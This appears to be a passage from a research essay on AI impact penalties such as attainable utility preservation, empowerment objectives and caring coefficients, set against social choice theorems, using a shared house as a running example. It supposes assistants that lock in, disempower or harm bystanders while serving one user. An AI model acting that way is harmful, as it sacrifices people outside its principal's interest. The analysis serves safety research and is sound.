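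Results from five tiny grids are little evidence of how the method would work in larger worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, wrote that it needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. They built a game for such tests from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A player earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, made of green cells, are fragile and earn nothing, so an agent that pursues only points destroys any in its way.

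SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the original method, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal that the agent generated itself. The agent first moved at random while a neural network learned to compress the game screen into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large, regardless of what it represented. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

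| Task | Damage to green cells, compared with the ordinary agent | Points, compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28 percent | Higher |
| Building, with more green cells | 63 percent | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39 percent | 111 percent |
| Removing patterns | About 75 percent | About the same |

A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, prevented more damage in the second and fourth tasks but resulted in fewer points. When the researchers replaced the learned goal with a random function of the screen, damage fell by 48 percent in the task with new cells and only slightly in the others. More than two auxiliary goals made results worse, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the small grids.

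In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said that in 2019 he had only an intuitive answer to why preserving the ability to pursue an arbitrary goal should protect anything people value. His answer was that abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. A dead agent can't pursue any goal, and a faster agent is better at pursuing most goals. He later proved theorems about why this happens.

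The SafeLife score counts damage to green cells because the researchers chose green cells to represent what people care about. The experiment therefore shows that an arbitrary goal can protect one chosen kind of object. It did not include a second person who cared about the yellow cells, and that limit matters more for a shared house.

### Random goals and real people

A randomly drawn goal can depend only on what the designer's description of the world records, so drawing goals at random is not fully neutral among goals. If a household robot's map leaves out the order of Ben's papers, none of its auxiliary goals can concern that order, and the robot can shuffle the papers without penalty. In SafeLife, the program shrank the game screen and reduced it to brightness values before passing it to the network, so the auxiliary goal could not depend on any detail lost in that step.

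As with reachability, the description also determines how strongly the penalty protects each thing the description records. Suppose a robot can quickly get to any of k states and stay there. If a goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages k/(k + 1). Suppose the robot's map divides Ana's studio into ten states and treats Ben's as one, for 11 in all. Losing the key to Ana's studio lowers the robot's average attainable reward from 0.917 to 0.5, while losing the key to Ben's lowers it only to 0.909. The penalty is 55 times as large for Ana's studio, even though the designer drew every goal at random.

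Distance has a similar effect. Turner and colleagues warned that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary goals. In SafeLife they used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward ten steps away is worth 74% of an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps away is worth 5%. A robot with that discount would be about 15 times as careful with something ten steps away as with something a hundred steps away, so people who live or work far from the robot would get less protection.

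All these abilities belong to the AI system, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also applied their criticism of reachability penalties to AUP. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner why AUP measures what the robot has lost, when a broken vase seems bad because the person can no longer use it. Turner answered that the robot's possible actions are known, while a person's are hard to list. He also said that if the robot stays able to do what the person wants, and the person stays able to correct it, then there is a limit to how much the person can lose. This assumes that the robot's ability to achieve a goal reflects how well the person would do. Turner acknowledged that it may not, since a robot might be able to consume more coffee per minute than its owner.

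Like a reachability penalty, AUP hardly discourages a robot from locking Ben in and keeping the key. Turner and his co-authors proved in 2020 that if an agent can make and undo a change in one step each, its attainable utility changes by at most 1 for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the small grids, the attainable utility for such a goal can be as high as 250.

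The connection through correction also assumes that a single person does the correcting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) models side effects as a game between one human and one AI system. The human reveals the goal after a delay, and until then the system stays able to pursue a range of plausible goals. If Ana can give the robot new instructions and Ben can't, its ability to serve Ben helps him only when Ana allows it.

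Even if each auxiliary goal stood for a real person, the average size of change would be a poor measure of neutrality. Suppose one action improves the robot's ability to serve Ana and Ben by 2 each, while another improves it by 2 for Ana and reduces it by 2 for Ben. The AUP penalty is the same for both actions. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Evan Hubinger (2019) suggested measuring the spread instead. He wanted to know whether a method of optimising would advance some goals more than others if it were applied to each of them, so he kept the sign of each change and took the standard deviation, which is 0 for the first action here and 2 for the second.

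Hubinger presented the formula as a starting point. It needs units that are comparable across goals, so that a change of 2 means the same for each. A commenter also pointed out that some goals are impossible to advance. If the list includes making paperclips and making perpetual motion machines, any competent method will help with the first and not the second, so it will look biased. The same problem would arise with people in place of goals whenever one person is much harder to help than another.

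### Can a penalty do without values?

In 2018, while developing AUP, Turner listed the properties he wanted in any measure of an AI system's impact. He wanted it to be "value-agnostic", so that a system could calculate it without complicated information about what people want. Designers need an impact penalty in case a system learns the wrong values, so a penalty based on learned values might fail at the same time. He also wanted the measure to give roughly the same result however the system represents the world. Using random goals over a designer's list of states does not guarantee this.

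Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, conjectured that no measure can meet the first requirement, being objective (independent of human values), and also be safe (it rules out every catastrophic plan) and useful (the system can still do things people want). Any two of these are easier to get. For example, suppose no plan can earn a task reward above 1, and the penalty is 2 for every plan except doing nothing. That penalty is objective and safe, but it isn't useful because the system never does anything.

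Shah's main example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about remaining the best at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. The program and its physical effects would have been the same, so an objective measure would have given it the same penalty. A penalty low enough to allow the harmless program in the real world would therefore also allow the catastrophe in the imagined one. Shah said that he hadn't proved the conjecture and didn't expect his arguments to convince everyone.

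Turner replied that people's goals don't have this form. A program can beat everyone at Go and still leave them able to switch it off and keep playing, so very little is permanently lost. He argued that real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, which is what AUP measures. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. Someone suggested the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people hold this as an all-or-nothing goal, since they also want less suffering when there is already some. He had worked on this approach for only two months and thought it was too early to call the problem impossible.

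Turner's reply makes a counterexample harder to find but doesn't refute the conjecture. It relies on a claim about what people value, namely that they can recover from most losses that leave their abilities intact. That may be true of people in general but not of someone whose only recording of a dead parent's voice was on the phone the robot wiped.

Turner also thought AUP would partly reflect people's wishes without learning them, because people switch off systems that do things they dislike, and being switched off changes what a system can do. Shah answered that if this effect was strong, the measure was no longer independent of values. The effect would also be uneven between people, because only someone who can reach the switch can influence the robot this way. In the shared house, that might be Ana alone.

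By May 2021 Krakovna mostly agreed with Shah. On AXRP she recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The loss matters only if the water was special in some way, and the robot can't tell whether it was without information about people's preferences. Krakovna thought a designer could add that information by choosing what the system's description of the world records, by weighting the options, or both. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching a system human values in general, but thought a separate penalty might make the system's reward function easier to understand.

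Turner withdrew his list in July 2020, saying he no longer endorsed grading measures that way. He did not say that Shah's conjecture was correct. In the 2021 interview, he still saw practical uses for penalties that keep robots from breaking things, but he had become less hopeful about using them to control very powerful systems. He said that even a perfect limit on impact would work like a knob, and that competing companies would each be tempted to turn it up a little further.

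Shah's argument applies more directly to neutrality among people, because it doesn't require an imagined world. Suppose a robot is about to clear out a shed. Ana wants the space, but the old papers inside are Ben's life's work. A penalty without information about values gives the clearance a single score. A high score stops the robot from clearing the space for Ana, and a low one lets it destroy Ben's work. The penalty would get this right only if some physical feature of the papers showed how much they mattered.

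If Shah is right, designers have to add information about values, and where people disagree they have to choose whose to use. For example, recording what kind of water is in the bucket protects someone who keeps rare fish, while omitting this information suits someone who just wants the bucket out of the way. The choice is easier for the worst outcomes. Almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction, so a penalty could use that shared wish without favouring anyone, though it would not settle what to do about the shed. If Shah is wrong, some objective measure can prevent every catastrophe and still allow useful work, but it could still favour Ana over Ben in everything short of a catastrophe.

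### Tea, coffee and later bargains

In 2021 Turner extended AUP to an agent that acts for several people, whom he called principals. In his example, one principal values only tea and the other only coffee. The agent starts out making one cup of each per step. At any time it can permanently specialise, making two cups of one drink per step and none of the other.

Suppose the principals have negotiated a weight of 0.6 on coffee and 0.4 on tea. Fixed weights like these are the standard result when principals share the same beliefs, as Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) explain in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

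| What the agent does | Coffee per step | Tea per step | Weighted score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps making both | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Specialises in coffee | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Specialises in tea | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The agent specialises in coffee, and the tea drinker never gets another cup of tea. Making both drinks scores 1.0 whatever the weights, but specialising scores more whenever the weights are unequal. A small bargaining advantage for one person can therefore make the other lose their drink completely and permanently.

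Turner objected that this can be bad for the coffee drinker too. Suppose the tea drinker may soon find a diamond, which is worthless to him but worth 1,000 cups to the coffee drinker. He has a reason to trade her the diamond for control of the agent only if the agent can still make tea. With a discount factor of 0.9, specialising at once is worth 20 cups to the coffee drinker. Waiting one step gives her one cup fewer, so she should prefer to wait if the chance of a diamond is above about 0.11 percent.

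Ideally the agent would work all this out, but it would need a detailed model of everything the principals might later trade. Turner proposed that it simply act as if they will renegotiate. He motivated this with a simpler problem, in which an agent doesn't know which of two goals is the right one and has a probability p of finding out at each step. The best policy then maximises the following reward, with the discount factor γ reduced to (1 − p)γ:

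θ u_coffee(s) + (1 − θ) u_tea(s) + [p / (1 − p)] × [ θ V_coffee(s) + (1 − θ) V_tea(s) ]

The first two terms are the weighted score from the table, with θ as the weight on coffee. In the added term, V_coffee(s) is the total the agent could produce for the coffee drinker if it served only her from state s onwards, and V_tea(s) is the corresponding total for the tea drinker. The added term rewards the agent for staying able to serve both.

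With γ = 0.9, an agent that can still make both drinks could produce 19 discounted cups for either principal, one now and two per step afterwards. An agent that has specialised in coffee could produce 20 discounted cups of coffee and no tea. At a weight of 0.6, the added term's second bracket is 19 if the agent waits and 12 if it specialises. This difference of 7 outweighs the 0.2 per step gained by specialising once p is above 2.8 percent.

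But the added term uses the same weights, θ and 1 − θ, as the original bargain. The less weight the tea drinker has, the less the agent gains by staying able to serve him.

| Weight on coffee | Gain per step from specialising in coffee | Value of p above which the agent keeps making both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 17 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 44 percent |
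| 0.95 | 0.9 | None |

At a weight of 0.95 or more, the agent gives up tea no matter how likely a change of goal is. Someone who took no part in the negotiation has a weight of zero, so the agent ignores their options. The term makes the agent less hasty and protects a principal with slightly less bargaining power quite well, but it doesn't correct an unfair bargain.

Turner pointed out that the two problems may not be equivalent. In the simpler one, θ is the probability that coffee is the right goal, while in the bargaining problem it reflects what the principals agreed to. Using the same number for both treats the person with less bargaining power as if he were less likely to be right.

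Ordinary AUP is more even-handed here. With one auxiliary goal for coffee and one for tea, specialising in coffee changes the first by 1 and the second by 19, an average of 10, and specialising in tea also gives 10. The negotiated weights do not enter the penalty, although they still affect the task reward. The list of goals now has the influence that the weights had before. If the designer lists hot coffee and iced coffee separately, and the agent can make either equally well, the average change is 7 for specialising in coffee and 13 for specialising in tea, so coffee drinkers get nearly twice as much protection as tea drinkers.

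Turner had spent less than 20 hours on the extension and had thought little about cases with more than two principals. He listed three problems it doesn't address. Someone still has to specify what each principal wants, so the agent no longer ignores people's goals. With several agents, one that can make tea may not let another make it. And an agent's ability to serve every principal doesn't help them if they can't correct it. If only the coffee drinker can give the agent new instructions, the tea drinker can't get it to make tea, even though it has kept the ability to do so.

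## Adding up several people's options

The obvious way to stop an assistant from sacrificing bystanders is to include everyone's options in its objective. The designer then has to combine several scores into one, and more than one method of doing so treats everyone alike.

### Adding the bystander's score

Yang and colleagues tried the simplest combination. They trained an assistant to maximise

J(user) + J(bystander)

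where each J is a person's total discounted empowerment over an episode. They returned to the 106 layouts, out of 110, in which an assistant working for the user alone had disempowered the bystander. With the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

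The paper doesn't specify whether the bystander's empowerment rose compared with the random assistant or with the one that served only the user. On the first reading, the sum removed any measurable harm in all 106 layouts. On the second, it left the bystander about as badly off as before in nearly half of them. In one layout that the paper describes in more detail, the user did worse than with the assistant that served only the user, but both people had far more empowerment and reward than with the random one.

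An assistant that adds the scores can still harm the bystander, but only if the user gains more than the bystander loses. For example, it would shut in a bystander who goes from two reachable squares to one, a loss of 1 bit, if that let the user go from four reachable squares to sixteen, a gain of 2 bits.

The designer can change this by giving the bystander's score a different weight. Yang and colleagues thought an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to protect a bystander might fit society's values better, but they left the question open. If everyone's score has equal weight, the user's share shrinks as more people are counted. In an office of twenty, a manager's scheduling assistant would give the manager a twentieth of the total weight.

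The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues thought might be unrealistic with many bystanders. A robot that doesn't know a visitor uses a wheelchair will count the upstairs rooms among her options.

### One score for the whole group

Yang and colleagues credited the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. That paper does define a "joint empowerment", but it isn't a sum of individual scores. It treats everyone's actions together as one message and measures how much the message can reveal about the next state of the world:

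joint empowerment = max I(everyone's actions; next state)

Van der Heiden and colleagues described this as the empowerment of the group "if seen as a single organism". They added it to the reward of AI agents that work as a team. In one test, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. Their collision rate was 13.3 percent, compared with 53.3 percent under a standard training method, and their success rate was 95.9 percent, compared with 80.5 percent. The agents shared a single reward, so it made no difference which of them had the options.

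Who holds the options matters to people with separate lives, but joint empowerment doesn't measure it. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end, one for Ana and one for Ben, and flipping either switch changes the light. Together they control whether the light is on, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if Ana had both switches and Ben had none.

A sum of individual scores has a different problem here, because it depends on what we assume about the other person when we calculate each score. If we assume that the other person leaves their switch alone, Ana and Ben each have 1 bit and the total is 2. If we assume that the other person flips their switch at random, the light reveals nothing about what either of them did, and the total is 0. Yang and colleagues assume random behaviour, so their estimate would give people no credit for something they control together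 in this way.

### Caring coefficients

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added up how well other people could do, instead of how many bits those people control. In their basic setting, an agent does its own task, stops, and leaves the environment to others. While it works, it earns its usual reward multiplied by α₁. When it stops, it also earns α₂ × F(s), where F scores the state s it leaves behind. They called α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

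They proposed several versions of F. V is a value function that someone might have and P(V) is its probability, as in their penalty for making others worse off than they started. Vᵢ(s) is how well person i can expect to do, averaged over the value functions that person might have. In the last two rows, a separate coefficient αᵢ for each person replaces α₂.

| Rule | Score for the state left behind |
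|---|---|
| Expected value | sum over V of P(V) × V(s) |
| Worst case | lowest V(s) of any V with a probability above 0 |
| No loss | sum over V of P(V) × min[ V(s), V(s₀) ] |
| Weighted sum of people | sum over i of αᵢ × Vᵢ(s) |
| Worst-off person | lowest αᵢ × Vᵢ(s) of any person i |

The worst-case and worst-off rules can disagree. If there is a one in a hundred chance that Ben wants something impossible, that possibility can determine the whole score under the worst-case rule. But it makes little difference to his average, which the worst-off rule uses.

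In one experiment, six agents enter a room one at a time, each through its own door, to play with a doll. The first agent has to decide where to leave the doll, and gives the six agents' value functions equal probability. Under the expected-value rule, it puts the doll near most of the agents. Under the worst-case rule, it puts the doll where the longest walk for any agent is as short as possible. Under the no-loss rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for the sixth agent.

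The coefficients matter as much as the rule. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested them in Craft-World, a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. Each step costs an agent 1 point. In the 2021 version of the paper, two agents work at the same time, and the second loses a further 100 points if it never gets the key.

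| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make the first return it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from caring about the other agent at all. The precise weight matters only for who goes first. Whichever agent waits loses 8 points, so with equal weights the two orders tie and the sum doesn't determine who waits.

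Larger weights can be wasteful. In another version, the second agent arrives after the first has left. At high weights, the first agent hauled extra materials to the factory for the second, which could have fetched them just as easily, and the agents' average reward fell.

An agent that cares more about a second agent can also harm a third. In another grid, the second agent has a garden on the shortest route to the exit and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The first agent walks through the garden if it puts a weight of 0 on the second agent, and around the garden if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

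Even equal weights can leave the same person until last. Suppose five agents may need a key, and the first agent can store it in a room that two of them can enter, a room that four can enter, or a common area open to all. The first agent chose the first room when the coefficient α₂ was 1, the second room when it was 5, and the common area only when it was 25. All five agents had the same probability of needing the key, so at a coefficient of 5, giving one more agent access was worth 5 × 1/5 = 1 point, the same as the penalty for a single step. The agent that can enter only the common area gets no access until the coefficient is high enough to outweigh the longer walk.

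The version published in 2022 adds tests in a shared kitchen, which show the advantage of modelling each person separately. After cooking with peanuts, an agent that imagined itself as the next cook cleaned the kitchen in the ordinary way, which took one step. The next cook had an allergy and couldn't use the kitchen. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' agent took the allergy into account and disinfected the kitchen, which took two steps. In another test, a tall agent that imagined itself as the next cook left the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it.

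The agent relies on a list of possible value functions and their probabilities, so it is agnostic only about which function on the list is the real one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggested building the list from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not work out how.

They also acknowledged that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that it is hard to find coefficients that correct for this. In the garden example, the designer set the loss at 20 points. If the designer had set it at 200, a weight of 1 would have been enough to get the fence built.

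### Three totals for the same house

The plans for Ana and Ben's house show how much depends on the rule even when nobody gets extra weight.

| | Total rooms | Total bits | Rooms for whoever has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 (Ana 16, Ben 1) | 17 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Plan 2 (Ana 9, Ben 2) | 11 | 4.17 | 2 |
| Plan 3 (Ana 3, Ben 3) | 6 | 3.17 | 3 |

An assistant that adds up rooms picks plan 1, one that adds up bits picks plan 2, and one that considers only the worst-off person picks plan 3. All three rules treat Ana and Ben equally, since swapping their names would leave every number in the table unchanged. Requiring equal treatment therefore doesn't narrow the choice between these plans.

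The rules differ in how many more rooms Ana must get to outweigh the loss of Ben's second room. When the assistant adds up rooms, two more are enough. When it adds up bits, Ana's rooms have to more than double, because Ben's are halved. Going from 9 to 16 is not quite enough, but if plan 1 gave Ana 19 rooms, an assistant adding up bits would choose it too. Under the worst-off rule, no number of rooms for Ana is enough, so the assistant would prefer plan 3 even if plan 2 gave her a thousand.

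Weights can't make up for the choice of unit. Suppose the assistant multiplies Ben's score by w before adding it to Ana's.

| Unit | Plan 1 wins | Plan 2 wins | Plan 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | w below 6.5 | never | w above 6.5 |
| Bits | w below 0.83 | w from 0.83 to 2.71 | w above 2.71 |

An assistant that adds up rooms never chooses the compromise in plan 2, whatever weight it gives Ben. An assistant that adds up bits chooses plan 2 if the weights are equal, but a weight of 0.8 on Ben would leave him with one room.

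Deciding whom to count has the same effect as choosing a weight. If Ben has two guests who can enter only the rooms he can enter, an assistant that adds up everyone's bits counts those rooms three times. This is the same as giving Ben a weight of 3, so the assistant switches to plan 3. An assistant that adds up rooms would switch only if Ben had six guests.

In the worst-off formula from the 2021 version of *Be Considerate*, a larger coefficient can harm the person it is meant to help. When scores are negative, as in Craft-World, a larger coefficient makes a person look worse off, which gives them more priority. Room counts are positive, so a larger coefficient makes a person look better off. If Ben's coefficient is 20, his rooms count as 20, 40 and 60 under the three plans, and Ana becomes the worst-off person in all of them. The assistant then picks plan 1, which leaves Ben with one room.

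### Weighting by evidence of agency

If nothing settles the weights, a designer might hope to derive them from facts about the world. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because more power helps people achieve almost any long-term goal. He says little about whom the AI should empower, but allows that the answer might include animals, the earth or even fictional beings, depending on how broadly the AI recognises agency.

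Cannell returned to the question in a comment on a 2023 reply, *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"*. Cannell accepted that it isn't clear how to combine the interests of many agents, and suggested empowering all agency in the world, "weighted roughly by observational evidence for that agency". Human altruism works similarly, Cannell thought, since children sometimes feel for objects they imagine as agents. Under this rule, nobody has to decide in advance which beings count, and animals that a list of people would leave out get some weight.

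Cannell gave no formula for the weight, which could mean two things. One is the probability that something is an agent at all. All healthy adults would then have nearly the same weight, but the evidence has to come from behaviour. Cannell's post mentions a definition of agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A newborn gives an observer little evidence of this, and someone who is almost completely paralysed may give less, however clear their wishes are. A firm that changes its prices whenever demand changes gives a lot. The weights would therefore depend partly on how easy each being is to observe.

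A long horizon would help the newborn, who has a lifetime of actions ahead, but not someone whose disability is permanent. Another problem is that Cannell counts corporations as agents alongside the people in them, so someone who owns three companies could benefit from four weights, one personal and three corporate.

A weight sets how much an animal's options count, but we would still have to work out what those options are. A commenter on Cannell's post had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. The 2023 reply proposes asking whether a plan gives more options "to the highest number of beings", which avoids the weights. But if every being counted equally, the insects in the garden would together count for more than Ana and Ben.

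The weight could instead measure how much agency something has. Cannell suggests defining agents as systems whose actions have a high channel capacity to future states, and empowerment measures that capacity. Under that definition, people who already have more power would get more weight.

Suppose the house starts with plan 3, and the assistant weights Ana and Ben by the bits each has at present. Their weights are equal at first, so the assistant maximises total bits and switches to plan 2. Ana now has 3.17 bits and Ben has 1, which gives her 76 percent of the weight. With the new weights, plan 1 scores 3.04 and plan 2 scores 2.65, so the assistant switches to plan 1. Ben now has one room and 0 bits, so his weight is zero and the assistant has no reason to let him out.

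## What the impossibility theorems of social choice rule out

Adding up rooms, adding up bits and considering only the worst-off person all treat Ana and Ben equally, but each leads to a different plan for their house. Social choice theorists have proved which rules are possible under which assumptions, and their results show what a designer has to assume before an assistant can rank the plans.

### Arrow's theorem

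In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine several people's rankings of the same alternatives into one overall ranking. For an AI assistant, the alternatives are its plans, and each person's ranking orders the plans by how many options they leave that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which for an assistant's plans amount to the following:

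1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever the individual rankings are.
2. Social ordering: the result ranks all the plans from best to worst, possibly with ties, and never goes in a circle.
3. Weak Pareto: if one plan leaves everybody more options than another, it ranks higher.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict ranking always becomes the overall ranking.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how two plans compare depends only on how each person ranks those two.

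Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and at least three plans. Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose Ana and Ben have a housemate, Cleo, and the assistant can choose among three plans.

| | Ana's options | Ben's options | Cleo's options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Plan B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

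Ana and Ben have more options under plan A than under plan B. Ana and Cleo have more under B than under C, and Ben and Cleo have more under C than under A. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle, and whichever plan the assistant picks, two of the three people would have more options under another plan.

Adding the counts gives a tie instead. Any rule that uses only these counts and treats the three people alike must also give a tie, because every plan has the same three counts, distributed differently among the people. But if plan A gave Ana 30 options instead of 3, the sum would favour plan A, while majority rule would still produce a cycle because nobody's ranking would have changed.

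The assistant could also let chance decide. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, would give each of the three plans a one-third chance. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects this rule with Nash learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers.

Other rules fail the fifth condition. One is the Borda count, which gives each plan points for its place in each person's ranking. If plans 1 and 3 are the only options for the original house, they tie, because Ana has more rooms under plan 1 and Ben has more under plan 3. Adding a plan that gives Ana four rooms and shuts Ben out completely breaks the tie, even though it is worse than plan 1 for both of them. Ana ranks the new plan between the other two and Ben ranks it last, so plan 1 now beats plan 3 by five points to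 four. If a search program generates the assistant's plans, the choice between Ana and Ben could depend on which bad plans it happens to find. Language models can have a similar fault. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the usual methods of training on human comparisons can act like a Borda count and are vulnerable to near-copies of an answer.

The first condition is sometimes stronger than an assistant needs. Suppose it has to park a shared wheelchair somewhere along a corridor, and everyone can do more the closer the wheelchair is to their room. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of people and preferences of this shape, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the winner is the middle person's favourite. But plans for a whole house rarely differ along a single line.

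### What each kind of comparison allows

Arrow's theorem applies when a rule can use each person's ranking but cannot compare one person's well-being with another's. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that the most promising way to avoid the impossibility result is to use information that allows such comparisons. An objective measured in bits makes them by assuming that a bit is worth the same to everyone. The theorem gives no reason to accept or reject that assumption.

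Replacing each person's ranking of the alternatives with numerical scores does not by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility. If nothing connects one person's scale with another's, stretching or shifting either scale on its own should not change the overall ranking. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds under this condition.

Requiring the rule to treat people alike makes the problem worse. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, proved that a rule that depends only on the scores must then rank all plans equally. Suppose one plan scores 0 for Ana and 10 for Ben, and another scores 10 for Ana and 0 for Ben. These must tie because they differ only in who gets which score. Changing Ana's scale so that 0 stays at 0 and 10 becomes 3, and Ben's so that 10 stays at 10 and 0 becomes 3, leaves the first plan at (0, 10)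 and moves the second to (3, 3), so (0, 10) ties with (3, 3). A different change of scale shows that (0, 10) also ties with (16, 9). So (3, 3) ties with (16, 9), although both people do better under (16, 9).

An assistant that is neutral among people therefore has to compare them in some way, or it has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The comparisons its designer accepts largely determine the rule it uses to choose. Kevin Roberts, d'Aspremont, Gevers and others worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows, from the 1970s onwards.

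| Comparisons the designer accepts | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| None between people | Ana has more under plan 1 than under plan 2 | One person's ranking decides |
| Gains and losses | Ana gains more than Ben loses | The sum |
| Levels | Ben has less than Ana | The worst-off person first |
| Levels, gains and losses | Both of the above | The sum, the worst-off person first, and rules in between |
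| Ratios within each person's scores, if all scores are positive | Plan 1 doubles Ana's score | The product |

All of these results except the one in the top row assume that the rule treats people alike. Each also requires some version of the Pareto condition, and several require further assumptions. For example, the result for levels requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and it needs a mild equity condition to exclude the opposite rule, which puts the best-off person first.

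Two plans illustrate the argument for the sum. One gives Ana 4 bits and Ben none, and the other gives Ana 1 bit and Ben 3. If people are treated alike, we can swap the names in the first plan, so we compare (0, 4) with (1, 3). If only gains and losses are comparable between people, subtracting 3 from Ben's score in both plans doesn't change their ranking. That leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the same apart from the names, so the original plans tie, as they do when ranked by their totals.

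If levels, gains and losses are all comparable between people, a designer can multiply the lower score by a larger number before adding. The size of that number determines whether the rule picks plan 2 or plan 3 for the house, as it does with a fixed weight on Ben's score. Every such rule treats Ana and Ben alike, whatever the number, so the designer still has to decide how much priority the worse-off person should get.

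### How often people act

The number of bits a person has depends partly on how often they can act, so comparing people's bits may require a judgement about their value even though a bit is a physical unit. Suppose the program records every room a person enters during an evening, and a person can choose any of their rooms each time they act. Someone with k rooms who acts m times then has m × log₂ k bits. The table shows the total for each plan when the slower person acts once.

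| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben act equally often | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.17 |
| Ana acts twice as often | 8.00 | 7.34 | 4.75 |
| Ben acts three times as often | 4.00 | 6.17 | 6.34 |

The assistant chooses plan 2 in the first case, plan 1 in the second and plan 3 in the third. Acting more often works like having a larger weight, so someone who acts less often gets less help. The designer could cause the same effect by accident, for instance by recording Ana's actions every minute and Ben's every two minutes.

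In this example, doubling the horizon for both people would double every total and leave the choice unchanged. A longer horizon can still favour one person if only that person's choices accumulate. Suppose the program evaluates only the final state, and Ana writes entries in a logbook while Ben walks between rooms. Each extra step gives Ana another entry to choose, but Ben still ends up in only one room.

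Multiplying people's bits instead of adding them would remove this effect, because doubling Ana's bits doubles the product for every plan. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied the case where each person's scores have a fixed zero but their own arbitrary unit. If all scores are positive, weighted products are the only continuous rules that rank a plan higher whenever it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If scores can also be zero, no continuous rule meets this condition.

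Ben has 0 bits under plan 1, so the product for that plan is zero however many rooms Ana has. If the assistant also counts a sleeping baby who has 0 bits under every plan, every product is zero, so the assistant has no reason to help anyone.

Another remedy, called relative utilitarianism, is to rescale each person's results so that their worst available plan scores 0 and their best scores 1, and add the scores. Plan 2 then scores 1.29, against 1 for each of the others, and the result no longer depends on how often anyone acts. But the rule fails Arrow's fifth condition. Adding a plan with 6 bits for Ben and none for Ana lowers plan 2's score to 0.96, while plan 1 still scores 1. Plan 1 now ranks above plan 2, although both plans give everyone the same as before.

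A designer may be able to compare people roughly, if not exactly. Pivato (2009) developed this middle position in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* and found that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice considerably. In the house example, suppose a bit for Ben is worth between half and twice as much as a bit for Ana. Plan 3 then never has the highest total, so only plans 1 and 2 remain. The assistant would still have to decide whether to give Ben a second room.

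### Control and what everybody prefers

None of Arrow's conditions gives people control over their own affairs. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) added the requirement that at least two people should each decide the ranking of some pair of alternatives alone. If Ana decides between w and x and prefers w, the social ranking must put w above x. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both this requirement and weak Pareto for every possible combination of preferences.

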